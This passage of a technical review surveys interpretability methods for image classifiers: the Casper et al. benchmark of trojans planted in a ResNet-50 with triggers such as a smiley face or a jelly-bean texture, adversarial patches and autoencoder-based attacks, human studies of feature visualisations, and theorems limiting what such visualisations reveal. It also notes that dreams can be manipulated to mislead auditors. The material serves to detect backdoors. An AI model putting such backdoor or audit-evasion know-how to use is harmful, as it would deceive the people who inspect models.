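The patches that did succeed suggest two sources of error. Patches of cats made the network mistake envelopes for cartons, which Casper and colleagues attribute to a bias in the training photographs. Patches of black and white birds made it see killer whales, presumably because its latent space does not separate the two patterns well. A person still has to work out what a set of patches has in common, and may not be able to. One set that made the network mistake one breed of dog, the redbone, for another, the vizsla,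 contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and any of these might have mattered.

### Finding faults that researchers planted

Nobody has a complete list of the false associations that a network has learned by itself, so the pasting test can confirm a finding but can't show what a method missed. Casper and colleagues therefore planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 and tested whether people could identify them. Each fault, also known as a trojan, links a trigger in the image to a wrong answer. They planted the faults by training the network further on ImageNet with a small number of altered or relabelled photographs:

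- Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the photograph. A smiley face, for example, meant "bullfrog".
- Four were styles applied to the whole photograph, such as the texture of jelly beans, which turned a piggy bank into a "ruler".
- Four were objects already present in the photograph. The researchers relabelled some photographs that contained a fork as "cicada", and did the same with apples, sandwiches and doughnuts.

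The network gave the planted answer on 92% to 98% of test photographs when the trigger was a pasted picture, 82% to 100% when it was a style and 31% to 43% when it was a natural object.

The researchers compared seven existing methods and two new ones, SNAFUE and a version of the feature-level attack that retrains the generator to produce many patches. For each method, 100 people saw ten images per fault and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 saw the images from all nine methods. The table gives the average percentage of people who chose correctly. Random guessing would score 12.5%.

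| Method | Pasted pictures | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, an earlier trigger-finding method | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Dreams of hidden units, Fourier space | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Dreams of the target class, Fourier space | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Dreams of hidden units, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Dreams of the target class, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patches made of pixels | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
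| Feature-level patches | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Feature-level patches, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| Natural patches from SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The three methods that rely on an image generator did best on natural objects. Class dreams did best on pasted pictures, but only with images generated by a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. Dreams with the same objective in Fourier space did no better than guessing. The network responded to the pasted pictures more than 90% of the time, so a dream without the trigger is poor evidence that the network has not learned it.

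Dreams of hidden units were less helpful than dreams of the class. For each fault, the researchers generated dreams of the ten penultimate-layer units that most increased the target class's output. They suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a combination of units, and that many of these units also respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues had encountered the same difficulty with units that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

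No method reliably revealed the styles, although the network had learned them about as well as the pasted pictures. This is partly because a patch can't easily show a style that covers the whole photograph, but the class dreams filled the whole image and didn't reliably reveal the styles either.

### How far to trust the survey

TABOR scored 27% on styles even though its images resembled random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like the correct option than like the others. Everyone in a group saw the same images, so their guesses could all favour the same option, and a useless method could score well above or below the 12.5% expected by chance on a given fault. Scores for single faults ranged from 0% to 100%. With only 12 faults, the 47% for feature-level patches has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so their lead over the next few methods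 could easily be luck.

The survey participants also had no training with such images. In a 2023 podcast interview with Filan, Casper described images from the retrained generator that were meant to reveal the fork. The images showed something like spaghetti in the middle, with grey stripes like the tines of a fork behind it. Only 1% of people chose "fork", and many chose "bowl". Casper thought he would have recognised the tines, because he knows that networks often respond strongly to stripes. The scores may therefore underestimate what an experienced researcher could find.

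MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists two challenges for a competition that ended in March 2024. One was to beat the 49% record with a new method. The other was to name, without multiple-choice options, four more natural-object triggers that the researchers had kept secret. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that a modified version of the retrained generator set a new record. Its developers also named all four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), while entrants who used SNAFUE found only the spoon.

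One other entry, TextCAVs, named all four without generating any images. It learns a linear map from the latent space of CLIP, a network that represents words and images in the same space, to that of the faulty classifier. The map turns a word such as "carrot" into a latent direction, and the method measures how much a small step along this direction would raise the target class's score. A method can therefore find such an association without dreams or adversarial images, provided that the right word is on the list it tests. Styles remained hard to identify in the competition, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether the methods fail to capture them or people fail to recognise them.

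### Do planted faults resemble learned ones?

The natural-object faults come closest to what a network learns by itself. The researchers changed some of the labels but not the photographs, so the network learned from a biased dataset. In the interview with Filan, Casper compared this to how a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs learns to associate tennis balls with dogs.

Planted faults may still be easier to find than those a network learns on its own. Casper and colleagues warn that training on altered photographs tends to produce unusually strong associations. This warning applies less to the natural objects, which produced the planted answer less than half the time. But the researchers also chose only triggers that the general public would recognise, while a network's own associations may involve combinations of features or patterns that have no name. Because the triggers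 were recognisable, the organisers expected methods with strong image priors to do well, according to *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*. A generator trained on natural photographs suits triggers that look natural, but could miss stranger ones.

A planted fault also lets researchers compare the faulty network with a clean one, which they usually don't have. Both entries that named all four secret triggers made this comparison. TextCAVs, for example, ranked words by how much more sensitive the faulty network was to them than the clean one was. A false association that comes from ImageNet itself would probably be present in both networks, so the comparison would not reveal it.

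The benchmark is therefore better at exposing a method's weaknesses than at proving that it works on real faults. A method that misses a fault as reliable as the jelly-bean texture may well miss weaker associations of the same kind. Success with a fork or a carrot is more limited evidence, and each natural association must still be tested on photographs.

### Attacks through a diffusion model's autoencoder

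More recent work replaces BigGAN with parts of newer image generators. *Latent Transfer Attack* uses the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion. It encodes a photograph as a latent vector and changes this vector until a classifier misreads the decoded image, leaving the autoencoder's weights alone. With g for the decoder, the search solves

max over z of E[ L(C(t(g(z))), y) ] − λ·P(z)

where y is now the correct class, so any wrong answer counts as a success. E averages over random changes of size and cropping, and P is the average amount by which the pixel changes exceed a limit of 16/255, or about 6.3% of the brightness range.

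The resulting changes are broader and smoother than those of pixel attacks, and in an example image they concentrate on the object instead of spreading over the background. They also transfer well between networks. Images made to fool a ResNet-50 fooled four vision transformers 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% for the best earlier attack. Passing unattacked photographs through the autoencoder caused errors about 10% of the time, so the search causes most of the errors.

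This is evidence that different classifiers share weaknesses to large-scale changes, and so are vulnerable to more than fine noise. It is less clear whether smoothness makes the attack transfer. The search normally smooths the latent change every ten steps. In a simplified version of the search, adding this step reduced the average success rate from 96.8% to 82.0%. But it also made the change weaker, so the comparison can't show the effect of smoothness alone.

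The changes are also fairly large. The limit on pixel changes is enforced only through a penalty, so changes can exceed it. The reported signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 7.7% of the brightness range, which is more than the nominal limit. In a study with eight participants, people judged only 19% of the attacked images to be originals, compared with 91.5% of untouched photographs. Some of the transfer may therefore come from visible damage that would confuse many classifiers, whether or not they rely on the same features. To learn which features the networks share, researchers would still have to describe the changes in words and test those descriptions on natural photographs.

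## Whether dreams help people predict what a unit responds to

A good description of a unit lets people predict how the unit responds to images that weren't used to produce the description. By the same standard, people who have seen a unit's dreams should predict its responses better than people who haven't. Researchers in Tübingen began to measure this in 2020. They found that dreams help, but that photographs from the dataset usually help more.

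### The two-image test

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images for one channel of InceptionV1 at a time. In the full version of the test, nine images that activate the channel strongly appeared on one side of the screen and nine that activate it very weakly appeared on the other. The references were either all dreams or all photographs from ImageNet. Participants had to pick which of two new photographs, shown in the middle, activates the channel more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

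Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took the test on 45 channels. They answered 82% of the questions correctly with dreams and 92% with photographs. Without references they scored close to 50%, so the dreams conveyed information about the channels. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with dreams.

A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied the number of references.

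| References | Dreams | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strong image only, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Publications often show a single dream for each unit, which is the least helpful arrangement in the table. Borowski and colleagues picked nine of the first 45 channels because they seemed easy to interpret, but participants did not do significantly better on these than on the random ones.

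Expertise made no significant difference either. Ten of the 23 people in the second experiment knew convolutional networks, and they did about as well as the other 13. Casper had suspected that an experienced researcher would interpret such images better than the public did in his survey of planted faults. This result doesn't rule that out, because the two tasks differ and a modest advantage could go undetected in groups this small.

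Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this test, because the two images in the question are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to show how a unit behaves on natural inputs. That is reasonable, but the test therefore doesn't measure how well dreams reveal responses to unusual inputs, such as the bright third pixel in the toy example.

### How a wrong idea can score 90%

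People can do well on this test with a mistaken idea of the unit. Suppose a unit responds to birds and not to branches, but a participant who has seen its top photographs concludes that it responds to branches. Branches appear in 90% of the photographs that activate the unit most and in 10% of those that activate it least. In 81% of questions, only the correct photograph shows a branch, so the participant answers correctly. In 1%, only the wrong photograph does, so the participant answers incorrectly. In the remaining 18%, both photographs or neither show a branch, so the participant guesses and is right half the time. The participant therefore answers 90% of the questions correctly.

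A colour or texture can mislead in the same way. If a unit responds to the faces of brown dogs, someone who looks only for brown will usually choose correctly between a brown dog and a blue sky. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

Reference photographs and the photographs in the question both contain such correlations from the dataset, so people can do better on the test by learning them. Dreams are supposed to be better at separating the cause of an activation from whatever merely accompanies it. To test this, researchers need questions in which one appears without the other.

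### Covering part of an image

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) created such questions by covering parts of photographs. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels on it. They placed the square where it left the unit's activation as high as possible in one copy and as low as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Someone who mistook the bird unit for a branch unit would tend to wrongly pick the copy that showed the branch and hid the bird.

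The experiments involved 323 people recruited online. For the main comparison, 50 people saw each type of reference and answered questions about units from nine layers. The researchers also scored simple rules that use no references.

| Reference images or rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No references | 60% |
| Dreams | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or in other forms | 66–67% |
| Rule: pick the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |
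| Rule: pick the copy whose square covers the more uniform region | 63% |

One of the "other forms" was a mixture of five photographs and four dreams. The other was a set of photographs blurred everywhere except at the patch that affected the unit most. The four types of reference did not differ significantly.

People who saw no references had no information about the unit, yet they still scored 60%. The dreams raised the score to 67%, which is 17 points better than guessing but only about 7 points above this baseline. A rule that ignores the unit and protects the main object would have scored 3 points above the baseline.

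These results don't support the claim that dreams convey causes better than photographs do. They show less clearly that the claim is false, because the test made it hard for any kind of reference to do much better than the others. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, took it themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants. Even the blurred photographs, which directly marked the important patch, did not raise accuracy, so something other than misleading references must have made the questions hard. For example, the two copies sometimes differed little in activation, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. A square that covers about a sixth of the picture may also hide both the bird and part of the branch.

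### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used only InceptionV1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) applied the two-image test to nine networks, including larger ones, vision transformers and a robustly trained ResNet-50. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed all quality checks.

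None of the newer networks scored higher than InceptionV1. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all the networks, and the most recent designs did slightly worse than the oldest. The researchers had reason to expect that larger networks would be easier to interpret, because a network with more units might need less superposition, so each unit could stand for fewer things. The experiment tested only single units, so it does not show whether other directions in the larger networks are easier to interpret.

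Photographs helped people more than dreams did in every network where the researchers compared the two. Dreams from the robust ResNet-50 helped significantly more than dreams from the standard version, which fits Engstrom and colleagues' finding that robust training makes dreams recognisable. Photographs were still far more helpful for the robust network, so an image can look much more natural without being the best guide to a unit's behaviour.

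Comparing networks is less fair for dreams than for photographs, because the recipe for making dreams was developed on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but they could not revisit every other choice. Some of the differences between networks may therefore come from how well the recipe suited each one.

Their most important result is that accuracy dropped when the photographs in the question were less extreme. In the standard test, these photographs come from the two ends of the unit's range. For ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on 400 million captioned images, the researchers kept the same references but used less extreme pairs. At the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, where an image still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 images do, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references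 and came close to 50% with dreams. With photographs, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The researchers did not test dreams at these levels because accuracy had so little room left to fall.

The unit might respond to one kind of thing when it is most active and to another when it is slightly less active, in which case the references would have shown the wrong kind. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found only one, which tapered off smoothly. This makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out, since two kinds of image can produce overlapping ranges of activation. In either case, people who had seen a unit's dreams could identify its most extreme photographs but had learned little about how it responds to less extreme ones.

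### Replacing people with an automated score

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore developed a score that a computer can calculate for each unit. The score correlates well with the human results, and the researchers checked its predictions in a new experiment with people. According to the project's interactive charts, Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score reproduces the human ranking of the nine networks.

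The score makes it possible to train networks to be easier to interpret, which is one of its intended uses. However, because it estimates how well people would do on the two-image test, it shares the test's weaknesses. If people can predict a unit's responses from colour alone, a high score may be an accurate estimate of their performance even though nobody understands the unit. Training a network to raise the score could produce more such units.

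Other measures assess the images themselves without involving prediction. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces automatic measures of how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and whether they show several distinct themes, and compares these measures with human judgements. Zhou and colleagues asked four people and two language models to rate the clarity of their new dreams. Such ratings can identify confusing pictures, but a clear picture of the wrong thing would also get a high rating.

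### Reconstructions with a feature reduced and increased

A recent method tries to show the cause of an activation by changing the activation itself. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, applied it to features that sparse autoencoders had found in two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. If h is the vector for one patch of the image, z the feature's activation there and w its direction, the method replaces h with

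h′ = h + (γ − 1)·z·w

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. The method changes only the patches where the feature is most active, and a separately trained decoder turns the result back into an image. This is in effect a latent traversal along one feature. In one example, the photographs that strongly activated a feature all showed birds with pale tails, but the feature could also have represented the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Increasing the feature turned the tail white, which favoured the pale-tail interpretation.

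Gu and colleagues tested these reconstructions with a stricter version of the two-image choice. The two photographs in each pair had to be more alike in their overall representation than 99% of random pairs, but the feature's activation on one could be at most 15% of its activation on the other. Large differences in subject or background were therefore less likely to reveal the answer. They tested 1,000 features for each combination of network and dataset, with five pairs per feature. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, replaced the human participants.

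The table gives its accuracy for DINOv3 on three of the datasets, followed by the average over both networks and all four datasets.

| Evidence shown | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence describing the top images | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% | 63.6% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
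| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% | 72.7% |

Adding the reconstructions to both kinds of photograph improved accuracy slightly, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, in seven of the eight combinations. Adding photographs with low activation to the top images raised average accuracy by about 5 points, and collecting these photographs requires no decoder or intervention. On ImageNet with DINOv3, the reconstructions reduced accuracy, by 3.3 points when the model saw them with the top images alone.

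The model may have compared the pictures by their general appearance without identifying the feature. Gu and colleagues examined this on 200 of the bird features by having the model summarise the evidence in a sentence and then answer from that sentence alone. With all three kinds of image as evidence, accuracy was 67.1% from the sentence and 72.9% from the images. Without the reconstructions, accuracy from the sentence was almost the same, at 67.3%. So the reconstructions helped when the model could compare images directly, but did not lead to a better description. Gu and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to describe everything the reconstructions show. Another possibility is that the model used visual similarities that have little to do with the feature's meaning.

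The reconstructions are not always faithful. When the researchers fed the edited images back into the network, the feature had increased or decreased as intended only 64.4% of the time. The comparison also lacks the no-explanation condition that was so informative in the experiment with covered photographs. It is therefore unclear how much of its 63.6% with a written description the model could have achieved from the two photographs alone.

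### How far the results support the case for dreams

A dream can show that a direction responds to things that often appear alongside its intended target. For example, one dream showed that a direction trained to detect cars also responded to roads. But experiments have not found that dreams generally help people predict responses better than photographs do. Photographs were better for predicting responses to whole images, and about as good as dreams for predicting the effect of covering part of an image.

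No experiment has compared dreams and photographs on the most favourable kind of question, such as a choice between a bird in flight and an empty branch. Gu and colleagues came close by using matched pairs of images that are similar overall, but they did not test dreams. Their results suggest that any such comparison should include references with low activation. Several of Borowski and colleagues' participants also said that the images with low activation had been important to their decisions.

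If dreams did poorly even on those questions, it might be because people cannot interpret them. A dream might also show behaviour that natural images do not elicit, so that even someone who interpreted it perfectly would make poor predictions. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that networks process dreams largely along different paths from natural images, which is evidence for the second explanation.

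## Whether a dream is processed like a natural image

A classifier can output "cat" after many different patterns of activity in its earlier layers. If a dream of the "cat" output unit produces different patterns from images of real cats, it reveals little about how the network recognises real cats. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether this happens in InceptionV1. They also proved that dreams alone cannot guarantee correct predictions about a unit, however well the search works.

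### Comparing dreams with photographs, layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues studied units in the output layer because each has a known purpose, to respond to one class. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten dreams of each with Olah and colleagues' method. They recorded the activations that the dreams and photographs produced in each layer, leaving out photographs the network misclassified.

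Spearman's rank correlation measured how similar a layer's activations were for each pair of images. It ranks the activations within each of the two lists and compares the ranks, giving 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity led to the same conclusion.

A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because even photographs of unrelated things share some activity. They therefore converted the correlation between a class's dreams and its photographs, r_dream, into a score:

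(r_dream − r_between) / (r_within − r_between)

Here r_within is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, and r_between is the average for photographs of different classes. A dream of a cat scores 1 if it resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. If r_within is 0.30, r_between is 0.20 and r_dream is 0.21, the score is (0.21 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1.

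Through about the first two thirds of the network, the dreams scored close to 0. In those layers, a dream of a cat produced activity about as similar to a real cat's as a photograph of a pizza would. The score rose in the last third, but the search was bound to produce some similarity there because it pushes the dream to activate the output unit, which can happen even when activity in earlier layers is different.

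The low scores extended beyond the earliest layers into layers whose units Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. Low scores in the earliest layers alone would not matter much, since a dream could differ from photographs in fine texture and still show a cat. But if the network recognises real cats partly by their paws, a good dream of a cat should activate the units for paws too.

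### Other reasons for a low score

Dreams might score low only because they are unlike the photographs in the training set. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated r_within and r_between using two other collections of photographs: ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for classifiers, and NINCO, which contains only things that belong to no ImageNet class. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than dreams resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

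They conclude that an ordinary change of dataset cannot explain the low scores, unless dreams are even further from ImageNet than NINCO is. The comparison is somewhat indirect, because it matches unusual photographs with each other. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would show more directly how much similarity an unusual image of a class normally loses.

The layout of a dream could also lower its score. The largest layer in the comparison has 802,816 activations, one for each channel at each position, so a cat's ear in the top left corner affects different activations from the same ear in the centre. Photographs vary in layout too, but a dream often repeats one pattern across the picture, so it could contain the right parts in unusual places.

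Some difference from photographs is desirable. Photographs of aeroplanes often include sky, which makes their activations more alike. If sky does not activate the "aeroplane" unit, a dream that isolates what does should leave out the sky, and would then score below 1. The missing sky can't easily explain a score near 0 in layers that represent parts of objects, because the dream should still contain wings, as the photographs do.

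The scores are less reliable in layers that barely distinguish between classes. The researchers excluded a layer only if r_within and r_between differed by less than 0.01. If the difference is 0.02, a shift of 0.02 in r_dream moves the score from 0 to 1.

They also tested only one network and one way of making dreams, and only units in the output layer. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study saw dreams of hidden units, so the result can help explain that study's findings only if those dreams also take unusual paths.

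*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports a similar difference for another kind of optimised image. The search makes sparse changes to a white canvas until an encoder represents it much like a target photograph. When the researchers gradually blended such an image into the real photograph, the blend's similarity to the target often fell sharply and recovered only once the photograph dominated. The optimised image was therefore not just a faint version of the photograph. The fall is weaker evidence of two separate paths, because blending two ordinary photographs of the same object might also produce an image that the encoder recognises poorly.

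### What a high score would show

Geirhos and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy dream. Suppose that all the cows in a dataset stand on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic dream of a cow on grass could produce the same activity in every layer as the photographs do and score close to 1, but still lead a viewer to conclude wrongly that the unit detects cows. Photographs that strongly activate a unit can mislead in the same way, even though they would pass the check because they are natural images.

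A dream needs a high score only if it is meant to explain how the network handles natural images. In the three-pixel example, the dream with a dark second pixel was informative even though no natural image looks like it. A dream with a low score can still reveal a real property of the network, but a researcher has to test on natural images whether that property matters for them.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) shows that dreams can get high scores if the search begins with a photograph x₀ and stays close to it. The search maximises

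v·f(x) − λ‖e(x) − e(x₀)‖

where e(x) is the list of activations in an early layer and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the photograph. When the researchers measured closeness in pixels, as adversarial searches usually do, they got faint patterns spread over the whole image. Measuring it in an early layer instead produced visible changes, concentrated in the parts of the image that mattered for the chosen unit.

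They then repeated the path comparison. With a moderate λ, the altered photographs resembled photographs of the class more than those photographs resembled each other, so they would score above 1 on the earlier scale. This is possible because each photograph has its own peculiarities, while the search strengthens the features the class shares. When λ was 0, the images drifted towards ordinary dreams, so starting from a photograph is not enough to prevent this. When λ was very high, similarity to the class remained high in the early layers but fell in the later ones.

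Some of this similarity comes from the method itself, which starts from a natural image and penalises changes to the early activations. A natural-looking result can also be misleading. When the researchers altered a photograph of an iguana to activate the "school bus" unit, features of a bus appeared, although the original photograph had strongly inhibited that unit. Someone who saw only the result might think the network had detected something like a bus in the iguana. The researchers therefore combine each image with a map of the areas that affected the unit in the original photograph.

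They also tested whether the images help people predict a unit's response. They chose photographs that activated a unit strongly but differed from its top dataset examples. Participants then picked which of two similar photographs would also activate it. They were right 58.4% of the time when shown the altered photographs, 55.9% when shown dataset examples and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for the altered photographs (p = 0.021), but its standard errors are about 5 points each, twice the 2.5-point lead over dataset examples.

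Like the method of Zhou and colleagues, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) does not maximise the activation. It takes photographs of a class, or image patches that strongly activate a hidden unit, and optimises a new image until each channel in several layers has a similar distribution of activations to those reference images. Suppose a channel for eyes has activations of 9, 9, 0 and 0 at four positions in a photograph. An ordinary dream might raise all four to 9 by filling the picture with eyes. *VITAL* sorts the activations from the photograph and the new image and penalises the differences between the two lists, which includes penalising the extra eyes.

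The new images are much easier to recognise than dreams made in Fourier space. A ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to 99.9% of the new images but to only 21.3% of the Fourier dreams, even though the search for those dreams had directly maximised the class's logit. CLIP recognised the intended class in 66.6% of the new images, 6.7% of the Fourier dreams and 69.1% of real photographs. The 58 participants in a study also rated the new images as clearer and described them more accurately.

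These tests measure whether an image shows the intended class, not whether the network processes it like a natural image or whether it helps people predict a unit's response. The method would probably do well in a comparison of processing paths, because it optimises something similar. It could also copy background that often appears with a class, such as the grass in photographs of cows. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues reduce this risk by weighting each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit, so the result depends partly on the accuracy of those estimates.

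### Why the highest and lowest activations are not enough

Improving the search might make dreams look and behave more like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues argue that this would still not make them reliable in general if the method only looks for extreme activations. Their argument is as follows:

1. Someone who understands a unit can predict its activation on new images.
2. Dreams reveal at most which images activate the unit most and least, and how strongly.
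3. Many different units could share the same two images and the same two activations.
4. Any rule for predicting activations from dreams must therefore be wrong about some of those units.

To state this precisely, let s(x) be a unit's activation on image x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Everything that perfect dreams could reveal is

Φ(s) = (x_min, x_max, s_min, s_max)

which lists the images with the lowest and highest activations, followed by those activations. A prediction rule D uses this information to predict the activation D(Φ(s))(x) for every image x.

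Proposition 1 gives the error of a trivial rule that always predicts the halfway value. For every unit and every image,

|s(x) − (s_min + s_max)/2| ≤ (s_max − s_min)/2

so the rule is never wrong by more than half the unit's range.

Theorem 1 states that no other rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule D and any unit s, there is a unit s′ with Φ(s′) = Φ(s) for which

max over x of |s′(x) − D(Φ(s′))(x)| ≥ (s_max − s_min)/2

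The two units have identical dreams, but the rule's prediction for s′ is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

Theorem 2 covers the easier task of predicting only whether an activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Let m = (s_min + s_max)/2 be the midpoint. For any rule and any unit whose activation varies, there is a unit s′ with the same Φ and an image x such that s′(x) and the prediction lie on opposite sides of m.

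Two functions of a single input x between 0 and 1 illustrate both theorems:

s₁(x) = x²⁰ and s₂(x) = 1 − (1 − x)²⁰

s₁ and s₂ both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their dreams are identical. But at x = 0.5, s₁ is about 0.000001 and s₂ is about 0.999999. A prediction of 0.5 is off by almost 0.5 for both, and any other prediction is further off for one of them. The two functions are on opposite sides of 0.5 for every x between about 0.034 and 0.966, which is 93% of the range.

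Small neural networks can compute functions that behave the same way. For example, 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1, while 1 − 2·ReLU(0.5 − x) rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays there. The proof uses pairs of functions like these.

### What a researcher would need to know about the unit

Knowing more about a unit rules out some of the alternatives. Geirhos and colleagues therefore examined ten classes of functions.

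| What the researcher knows about the unit | Can dreams predict its activation, exactly or approximately? | Can they tell whether it is closer to the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| Training minimised the network's average error | No | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
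| It only rises, or only falls, as its inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is linear, apart from a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, apart from a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It always has the same activation | Yes | Yes |

"No" means no rule works for every unit in the class. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. This rules out s₂ but not s₁, and the guaranteed error falls from half the range to a quarter.

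The rate L connects dreams with adversarial examples. If an activation is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and can rise by at most 1.5 per unit of x, its value at x = 0.5 must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. If it can rise by up to 2 per unit, its value there could be anything from 0 to 1. A network that is vulnerable to small input changes must be steep in some directions, and robust training makes it less steep. Geirhos and colleagues infer that dreams should be more reliable for sufficiently robust networks. However, the limit on steepness has to be strict, which in this example means less than twice the average slope between the two extremes.

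Erhan and colleagues' dreams of first-layer units displayed the units' weights exactly. The result for linear units differs because the theorem constrains the search differently, allowing every pixel to take any value from 0 to 1. Under that constraint, x₁ + x₂ + 4x₃ and 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ both have their maximum of 6 at (1, 1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0, 0). But on the image (0, 0, 1), the first gives 4 and the second gives 2, which are on opposite sides of the halfway value of 3.

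If the search instead fixes the image's length, the dreams are (0.24, 0.24, 0.94) and (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), and each gives the weights up to a common factor. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that penalties or unlimited pixel values could make linear units predictable. The constraint on a search can thus add information that the unconstrained maximum lacks, though this exact recovery of the weights depends on the unit being linear.

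### How much the theorems rule out

The theorems prove that a misleading alternative s′ always exists, but not that training often produces one. Geirhos and colleagues note that their counterexamples are simple functions, which a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often networks learn them. Someone with access to a network can also alter its dreams with almost no change in accuracy, so Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on dreams.

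Even the row for trained networks rests on very weak assumptions about training. In the proof, we can construct a trained network with a given s′ because we are free to choose training data that make s′ the best solution. A researcher who studies an ImageNet classifier knows which photographs it was trained on, and many of these alternatives might not fit those photographs. No theorem yet shows how far knowing the training data narrows the possibilities.

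Experiments with people suggest that real units are more predictable than the worst case. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, participants chose the right photograph 82% of the time after seeing dreams. Geirhos and colleagues reply that this does not contradict their theorem, because a person's way of reading dreams may suit some units and fail for others, and people cannot tell in advance which. This is true of any single unit, but most of the units in the experiment were chosen at random, so the result is evidence that people's way of reading dreams suits InceptionV1's units fairly often, at least for extreme photographs.

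The theory matches the evidence better for less extreme photographs. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, accuracy with dreams fell nearly to chance at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. The functions x²⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)²⁰ show how this could happen, since they agree at both extremes and differ almost everywhere in between. The theory may not fully explain the drop, because the photographs also become harder to tell apart as their activations get closer.

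Geirhos and colleagues also tested their theory's prediction that people find simpler units easier to interpret. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started a search from each of the unit's top 20 photographs and measured how much the gradient turned between steps. The gradient turns little if the unit is nearly linear around the photograph. Units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps were easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36), but the correlation weakened with later steps included. A measure of how far the whole search strayed from a straight line had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary.

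The easiest premise to drop is that a researcher has only the extremes. More top images add little, because two units can share ten peaks and still differ close to each of them. Images from the middle of the range are more useful. For example, a single measurement at x = 0.5 would distinguish x²⁰ from 1 − (1 − x)²⁰. Such measurements can provide statistical evidence about the kinds of image a researcher samples, but they cannot guarantee correct predictions for every image.

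### Curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) collected this kind of evidence for ten neurons in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 and concluded that each detects curves of a particular orientation. The neurons' dreams suggested this from the start, and they still showed curves when the researchers added a diversity term.

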